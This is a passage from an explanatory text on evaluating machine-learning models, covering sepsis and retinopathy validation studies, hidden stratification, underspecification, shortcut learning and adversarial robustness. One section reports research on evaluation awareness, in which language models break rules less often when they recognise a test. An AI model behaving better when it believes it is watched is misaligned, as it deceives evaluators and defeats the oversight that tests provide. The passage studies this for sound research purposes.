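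The formula assumes scores between 0 and 1. A related problem can arise without a change of hospital. If nearly all of a model's scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51, it can have the same ROC curve as a model whose scores are spread from 0 to 1, but a tiny bias in its scores would reverse many of its classifications.

A hospital can fix a shifted threshold by choosing a new one using data from its own patients. This requires labelled local cases, including enough positives to estimate sensitivity. Hospitals often buy a finished product hoping to avoid collecting such data.

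### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations. Those counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

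At least part of the gap comes from the labels rather than the new group of patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. His team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. An alarm that goes off after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can raise the AUC without helping anybody. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

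The figure of 0.63 was also measured at one medical centre, using one definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. To make the sites comparable, they looked for the score cutoff at each site that would give 60% sensitivity.

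| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

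The new model performed much better than the first version and beat it at every site. Its AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the threshold needed for the same sensitivity ranges from 14 to 37 across sites. Part of that spread may come from the tuning, which in effect gave each site a slightly different model. Whatever the cause, if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of the cases the study counted there.

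Wong and colleagues attribute much of the variation in AUC to case mix. Infections that patients already have when they arrive are easier to predict than those that develop during a complicated hospital stay, and the two sites with the higher AUCs had more sepsis that began in the emergency department. The table also shows that prevalence alone doesn't determine predictive value. MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's sepsis rate but a higher positive predictive value, because its specificity was much higher.

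Even the 60% sensitivity may be too high. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis. If those cases count as misses, Michigan's sensitivity is about 42%. The alerts may also have influenced the labels. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. The researchers acknowledge that this could inflate the accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new model.

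### Seven retinopathy programs in two cities

The trial of IDx-DR tested one program in the setting its makers intended. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven such programs on photographs that clinics already take. The researchers invited 23 companies to submit their software, and five did, though the maker of IDx-DR was not among them. All seven programs had regulatory approval somewhere or were already in clinical use. The researchers ran them on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, using the original assessments of the veterans' health service as labels.

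The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%. Experts then re-examined a subset of 735 encounters, so that the health service's own graders could be scored too. On that subset, the service's graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Only one program was statistically indistinguishable from them on both measures. Two had higher sensitivity (93%) but lower specificity. One program caught only 74% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease, while the service's graders caught all of them in readable images.

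These figures aren't directly comparable with the 87% sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial. The veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy, including mild disease, whereas the trial counted only more-than-mild disease. An unreadable photograph also counted as a reason for referral in the veterans' data.

The programs' positive predictive values ranged from 42% to 63% in Seattle and from 25% to 39% in Atlanta. The difference in prevalence alone could produce most of this drop, so the drop does not by itself show that the programs failed to carry over from one city to the other. About 30% of encounters in Seattle called for a referral, compared with 15% in Atlanta. A program with 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity in both cities would have a positive predictive value of 54% in Seattle and 33% in Atlanta.

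The case mix also differed. Among patients with retinopathy, 21% in Atlanta had one of the two most severe grades, compared with 4% in Seattle. Atlanta routinely dilated patients' pupils and Seattle did not, and 16% of Seattle's encounters had unreadable photographs, compared with 2.5% of Atlanta's. Unreadable photographs counted as positives and made up more than half of Seattle's positives. A program's sensitivity therefore largely measures how well it detects bad photographs in Seattle, but mostly how well it detects disease in Atlanta.

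### Failures that an average hides

Case mix can make a score misleading even on the original test set, if the cases that matter most are a minority of it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. The usual treatment is a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUC was 0.94 on the 80% of pneumothorax cases in the test set that had a drain, and 0.77 on the rest.

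Patients with a drain are already being treated, while those without one may die if nobody notices the collapsed lung. The model was therefore weakest on the patients who most needed it. If a hospital used the model only to find untreated cases, the relevant AUC would be 0.77.

The researchers use the term hidden stratification for cases like this, in which a label covers several distinct groups that nobody has recorded separately. They found a milder example in a model for hip fractures, with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures, which are the ones for which a doctor would most want help. (There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90% is a rough figure.)

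A developer can find such groups by labelling every subtype in advance, but this is slow and finds only the subtypes that someone thought of. The developer can also audit the errors, as the radiologist did, but then a person has to spot the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried running a clustering algorithm on the model's internal features, which needed no subtype labels. For the chest X-rays, it returned a high-error cluster in which 17% of the cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did, a strong clue to the problem. On a dataset of limb X-rays, it barely separated the subtypes.

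Despite later work, this search is still not routine. Developers usually compare scores across the attributes they have on file, such as age or sex, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always correspond to those attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a problem with clustering a network's internal features. Training tends to remove differences that are irrelevant to the label, such as how a machine acquired the image, so the features may no longer contain the difference that explains the errors.

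### When one accuracy predicts another

There is good evidence that held-out scores are informative about performance under other conditions, at least for comparing models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each one on held-out data from its training distribution (in-distribution) and on data from a different one (out-of-distribution). One pair of datasets was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers collected by closely following the same procedure. Another out-of-distribution test used satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst.

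A model's accuracy on the first dataset predicted its accuracy on the second remarkably well. After a standard rescaling, the models lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the real numbers. The fitted line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2 and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data only moved it along the fitted line.

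The line is generally not the diagonal, so accuracy still changes. For example, with the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% accuracy falls to 78% and one with 95% falls to 87%, so the better model remains better. Someone choosing between two models can therefore learn a lot from their held-out scores, but needs labelled data from the new setting to fit the line and predict how accurate either will be there.

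This regularity is much stronger than people expected from theory. The classical guarantee is only that the two accuracies differ by no more than some distance $d$ between the distributions, $|\text{acc}_{\text{in}} - \text{acc}_{\text{out}}| \le d$. If $d$ is 0.4, a model with 90% accuracy on the original distribution could have anything from 50% to 100% on the other, and the ranking of models could change completely.

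Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On images of breast cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy at hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% (chance, for this task) to 95% at a hospital outside it. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread in accuracy but didn't remove it.

### When the relation breaks or reverses

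In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which models with better held-out accuracy did worse on data from a different distribution. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images after adding a spurious link between region and label and corrupting labels at random with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised the training set, including its wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on the original distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. With clean labels, the relation was positive, as it usually is. It was also positive, but weaker, when the researchers kept the labels noisy and stopped the models from memorising them.

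The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which adds up weighted features and classifies by the sign of the total. A few features carry the signal, and the rest are irrelevant. To memorise a wrong label, the model has to put weight on irrelevant features that happen to identify that example. Each weight does little harm on familiar data, but a shift that pushes many of those features in an unhelpful direction adds up. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for a case the model had classified as positive, the chance that the shift reverses the verdict is at least

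$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of irrelevant features with non-zero weight, $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of those weights, $\gamma$ measures how directly the shift works against them, $\sigma$ is the randomness of the shift and $C$ is the largest total that any case had to begin with. The theorem requires that $C$ be no larger than $\tau\gamma k$.

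Suppose that $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $C = 50$. With 250 irrelevant features in use, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. With 500, the average push is $0.2 \times 500 = 100$, twice the largest total, and the model gets at least 92% of these cases wrong. With 1,000, the error rate on these cases is over 99.99%. More training data can make this worse, because if the rate of mislabelling stays constant, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

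The researchers created the spurious link themselves and used a corruption probability of 0.5, which is far higher than in most real datasets. So the experiment shows that the relation can reverse, and why, but not that it often does.

Work on unmodified benchmarks gives more direct evidence of how often good scores fail to carry over to new conditions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight-line relationship between accuracy on the original and new datasets is often a product of averaging over very different examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new dataset for examples that the most accurate models tend to get wrong. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and separated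 out examples that are simply hard to classify. Across widely used benchmarks, they found subsets where this relationship breaks down. A search for failures will find some in almost any large dataset, so it matters that the examples in these subsets have something recognisable in common.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that many of the benchmarks that show the straight line contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. In the earlier example, this would mean that the cows in the new photographs are still mostly on grass. A model that relies on grass does well on such a benchmark, so its score doesn't show whether relying on grass is safe.

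Accuracy on the line is a good reason to prefer the model with the better held-out score when nothing else is known about the new setting. But it doesn't justify skipping tests in that setting, because the original test data can't show whether it is one of the exceptions.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

All of these scores are averages over some population. Someone who cares about robustness may want to know instead how the model does on its worst group, or against the worst change that someone could make to each input. With the penalty $\ell$ as before, the three quantities are

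$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

$$R_{\text{group}}(f) = \max_{g}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y) \mid g\right]$$

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

In the second, $g$ ranges over groups the evaluator defines. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) forms them from combinations of the label and an irrelevant attribute. In the earlier example, the groups would be cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If a model is wrong on half of a group that makes up 1% of the data, and on 1% of all other cases, its average error is about 1.5% but its worst-group error is 50%.

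Small groups make worst-group scores unreliable. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most of the datasets had only two examples of each minority group, and the scores used to choose between models greatly overestimated performance on the final test. A model that guesses between two classes has a one in four chance of getting both examples right, which gives it a perfect score on that group. Among 20 such models, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is over 99%.

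In the third formula, $\Delta$ is a set of permitted changes to the input, and for each case an attacker picks the most harmful one. The best-known examples are in image classification, where $\Delta$ usually allows every colour value to move by a small amount $\epsilon$. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the attacker moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that its weight dictates, which shifts the total by

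$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose a linear model multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of size 0.01 and adds the results. If an attacker can move each value by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses each direction to push the total the same way, the total moves by 0.92. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by less than 0.02. This is why a model can be nearly unaffected by random noise and still fail against deliberate changes that people can hardly see. Neural networks aren't linear, but small changes add up similarly in them. An ordinary network that classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly gets almost none right when an attacker can move each colour value by 8 steps out of 255.

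The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the model during training and then train it on them. This helps a good deal, and by 2025 the best entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, classified roughly three-quarters of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. That is still well below the accuracy of ordinary networks on unaltered images, and it applies to only one kind and size of change. Larger changes, or a different kind such as rotating the image, can still make the same model fail. The measured figure is also an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, since testers can't try every permitted change, and new attacks have broken many defences that first looked effective. Some methods can prove that no permitted change will alter a given classification, but they usually make the model considerably less accurate.

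### Systems that can recognise a test

With recent language models, the test itself can also cause a shift in conditions. Test scenarios often look artificial, and if a model can tell them from real use and behaves differently in them, its score estimates its behavior in tests rather than in real use. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. The term need only mean that the model's outputs depend on whether the input looks like a test, not that the model is conscious.

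Suppose a model breaks its rules in 0.1% of the cases that look like tests and in 2% of the others. If 90% of the test cases look like tests, the measured rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.29\%$$

If real use never looks like a test, its failure rate is 2%, about seven times the 0.29% rate in tests. Running more tests of the same kind only makes the estimate of the 0.29% more precise, and a bound from a run without failures would also apply only to test conditions.

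In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The trained models did so much less often in tests, but their written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. The models broke the rules less often when the researchers altered that reasoning to strengthen the suggestion, and more often when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, though it is hard to say how much. Anthropic has since reported that its own models misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test.

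Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations and real tasks. They can also measure behaviour in actual use, where there is no test to recognise, but then somebody has to find the failures among millions of ordinary cases.

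## Can two models with the same score behave differently?

Two models can have the same held-out likelihood, sensitivity and specificity and still give opposite answers on a new case. Take the cows and camels again. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the animal has a cow's shape and −1 if it has a camel's, and let $x_2$ be 1 for a grassy background and −1 for sand. A model gives the probability of "cow" as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a x_1 + b x_2)}}$$

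Suppose every cow in the training and test photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so shape and background identify the animal equally well. A model that uses only shape and a model that uses only the background can then both give the correct animal a probability of 95% in every test photograph. They would have the same log-loss, and the same sensitivity and specificity at every threshold. But for a photograph of a cow on sand, the first model would give "cow" a probability of 95% and the second would give it 5%. A larger test set with the same pairing of animals and backgrounds would not reveal this difference.

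D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that a training procedure could return, and $R_P(f)$ the expected error of model $f$ on the training distribution $P$. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal models are

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \right\}$$

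The procedure is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many models, which is a problem when they behave differently on other data. A developer who looks only at $R_P$ has no reason to prefer one member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ to another, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the procedure returns. $\mathcal{F}^*$ may well include a model that does what people want, but nothing ensures that the procedure will return it.

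Two models with the same score can behave differently even when their equations are right. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic using a standard model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first and about 4.5% in the second. Epidemiologists address this with other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

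### Retraining with a different random seed

Nobody can list all the near-optimal settings of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained the same model several times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one required behaviour.

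| Kind of stress test | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compares scores across subgroups of the ordinary test set | Accuracy of a skin-condition classifier by skin type |
| Shifted | Measures the average score on data that differ in a specific way | Accuracy on blurred or pixelated photographs |
| Contrastive | Changes one thing in each input and compares the outputs | Replacing "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence |

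The sign of underspecification is that the copies' scores on a stress test spread out in a way that their held-out scores don't predict. If the test were simply harder, all the copies would do worse by about the same amount.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, they averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. But two copies with nearly equal accuracy gave different labels to about half of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with a quarter of ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

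In the language experiments, the researchers trained BERT, a language model from Google, five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to each of several tasks. In one task, the model decides which noun a pronoun refers to, and all 100 copies had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured how closely each copy's associations between professions and gender matched US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across copies, about as wide a spread as the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers had found across different types of model. A copy's accuracy barely predicted its stress test result, with a rank correlation of 0.08 between the two.

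In another task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test set. On HANS, a test in which sentences can share many words without one following from the other, accuracy varied much more and had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on the main test set. For sentences with spelling errors, the rank correlation was about 0.4, so accuracy on the main test set was somewhat predictive there.

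D'Amour and colleagues also examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US veterans' health service. They trained 15 versions, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. On held-out data, the versions' area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for prevalence, ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that aren't needed to diagnose the condition. These changes should barely affect the predictions of a model that relies on the patient's physiology. All the versions got worse, some much more than others. Two versions that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

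The evidence from medical imaging is weaker. Ten copies of a retinopathy classifier varied more in AUC on images from an unfamiliar camera than on the ordinary test set, and the difference was larger than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also tested a skin-condition classifier on four skin types and found variation beyond sampling noise in only one (p = 0.03). They call this finding exploratory, and four tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one result that strong by luck.

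Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. The same researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants in a medical database. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between a score's performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

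### When the best score requires a misleading cue

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a model can't get the best held-out score without using a misleading cue. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so the ink adds information about the diagnosis, and a model that uses it will score better. But the classifier is supposed to help doctors make the diagnosis, so they wouldn't have marked the lesion yet when they used it. In the cow example, by contrast, the model that uses only shape already has the best possible score.

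Underspecification and structural failure have different remedies. If a procedure is underspecified, developers can add a requirement that rules out the bad models without lowering the held-out score. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues trained the kidney model without time stamps, and it scored just as well on held-out data. With a structural failure, removing the cue lowers the held-out score, so a developer who selects models by that score will put the cue back.

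### Shortcut learning

Training often favours one member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ over the others, and it may not be the one people want. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. It learned to use position, and did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

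Log-loss contributes to this because once a network can predict the training labels from an easy cue, its loss is already close to zero, and learning a harder cue would reduce it very little. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers not attribute a high-level ability to a model if a shortcut would explain the result. Their warning applies to claims about what a model understands, since people tend to assume that a network that recognises objects as well as they do must also rely on shape.

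A model can raise its score with a shortcut, such as recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When these two sets are combined, about 91% of the positives come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negatives from the NIH. A rule that flags every Mount Sinai X-ray therefore has a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 80% on the combined data, without using any information about the patients' lungs.

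A neural network could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Its AUC was 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana, although that estimate rests on just 39 pneumonia cases. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. A tenfold difference in prevalence raised the AUC on combined test data but not on the Indiana data.

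In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a structural failure, because knowing the hospital helps a model predict the labels in the combined data. The term "shortcut" covers both kinds of failure.

### Answering questions about missing images

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, allow a simple check for shortcuts: remove the image and ask the same question. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with six models, using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. On the questions from *JAMA*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 85% with images. Without them, Gemini scored 75% and o3 scored 83%, so two models with the same score lost very different amounts. (Models sometimes refuse to answer when an image is missing, which counts as an error, so a larger drop can also mean that a model is more cautious.)

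Some of these questions describe the patient in enough detail to be answered without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required the image. Random guessing would get 20% right. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, even though the right answer was still listed. This suggests that much of the 38% came from familiar combinations of questions and options.

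A model that scores well without images may still use them when it has them. GPT-5 scored 29 percentage points higher with the images on those 175 questions. Changing the image tests more directly whether a model uses it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, so it often failed to choose the newly correct option. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

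*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four more models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them would still keep 31% of its accuracy.

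The same researchers also trained a small language model that could not process images on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%.

Telling a model to guess the answers without images, then deleting the questions it gets right, would leave in other questions that it can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it to guess than when they left the image out and didn't mention it.

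Some benchmarks do depend on their images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean questions from many academic disciplines, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 45% to 20%. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), openly available models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on the benchmark's basic questions without images. A small drop can also be due more to the questions than to the model. On *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), which tests judgements about groups of people, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points without images, and human participants also lost only 4.0.

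### Training models to be different

Retraining with new seeds can miss underspecification if every copy learns the same shortcut. In *NepOOC-M* (2026), researchers trained models to judge whether a caption misrepresents its photograph, then replaced the test photographs with black rectangles or photographs from other examples. In every seed, at most one of the 228 predictions changed. Comparing seeds would have suggested a stable model without revealing that none of the copies needed the photograph.

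In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train several models at once and force them to rely on different features. The paper defines the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes, $\text{vol}(\mathcal{H}')/\text{vol}(\mathcal{H})$. Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains every model that the chosen design can express, and $\mathcal{H}'$ is the largest subset whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but disagree with each other on almost every input from a different distribution. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for yes-or-no predictions, because if model A disagrees with model B on an input, and B disagrees with model C, then A and C must agree.

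Their training method uses a weaker condition. The gradient $\nabla_x f$ describes how a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly, and the method adds a penalty for each pair of models whose gradients point along the same line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \cos^2\left(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\right)$$

In the cow example, the gradient of the total $a x_1 + b x_2$ is $(a, b)$. The penalty is 0 between the shape-only model $(3, 0)$ and the background-only model $(0, 3)$, and 0.5 between the shape-only model and one that uses both equally, $(1.5, 1.5)$. With real images, this penalty alone mostly produced models that each relied on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

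One test of the method used collages of four small pictures, such as a digit and a vehicle. In training, each picture was enough to predict the label. In each of four test sets, only one picture still matched the label. Ordinary training produced a model that was almost perfect when the digit matched and no better than chance on the other three sets. The new method, which used eight models and some further training and combining, averaged 85.4% accuracy across the four sets. Training directly on data from each test condition gave 85.5%.

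Those results assume that someone uses each test set's labels to pick the best model for it. The method produces alternatives, but choosing between them requires information that the original test data don't contain, such as a domain expert's judgement or some labelled cases from the new setting. A small number of labelled cases may be enough. Teney and colleagues also tested the method on images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. Ordinary training reached 68% accuracy at a new hospital, and the best of their models reached 82.5%. Accuracy on the original hospitals' data did not identify the better models, but accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) correlated at 0.999 with accuracy on all of them.

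### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians noticed much earlier that many models can fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is below some limit, so it is nearly the same as $\mathcal{F}^*$. Teney and colleagues point out that the two ideas differ mainly in emphasis, because work on underspecification concerns behaviour on other distributions.

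Models with the same score can also disagree on ordinary test data, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they never err on the same case. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 had almost identical accuracy, but a typical pair gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two medical models that each have a sensitivity of 90% may miss entirely different patients, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on which random seed the developer used.

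### How much underspecification matters

Almost any two neural networks will disagree about some inputs, and most of those disagreements are harmless. Disagreeing about random noise, for example, doesn't make two X-ray models any worse. Teney and colleagues restrict their definition of underspecification to natural inputs because otherwise practically every model would count as severely underspecified. Even a realistic stress test matters only if the change it makes could occur in use. If a hospital will always order blood tests on the same schedule, a kidney model that relies on that schedule may work well there for years.

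Miller and colleagues found a strong relationship between accuracy on old and new data, but they compared models with widely different accuracies. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy, so the two findings are compatible. A held-out score can separate good models from bad ones and still be useless for choosing among the best. The ObjectNet results fit both findings, since the choice of seed barely changed average accuracy there but changed many individual answers.

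A more serious limitation is that stress tests cover only the behaviours somebody thought to check. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Across the 100 BERT copies, scores on most pairs of stress tests were only weakly correlated, except for some pairs designed to check the same thing. Averaging many copies doesn't reliably help either, because the average includes the bad ones.

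### Do larger pretrained models help?

Pretraining on more data seems to help, but copies of a model can still behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a huge collection of other photographs. Its copies were twice as accurate as ResNet-50's on ObjectNet (52% compared with 26%), and pairs of copies disagreed half as often. But their accuracy varied more on photographs with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. All the BiT copies started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment doesn't measure variation from pretraining, which did matter for BERT.

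The evidence on more recent models is mixed. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better even under stress tests, but they describe the gains as modest. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, and some newer versions did so more often than their predecessors. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

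These studies compare products that differ in size, training data and much else, so they can't show how much would change if a developer trained the same model again. Repeating D'Amour and colleagues' experiment on a leading model would require several complete training runs, each of them very expensive.

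## What does a high likelihood say about a generative model?

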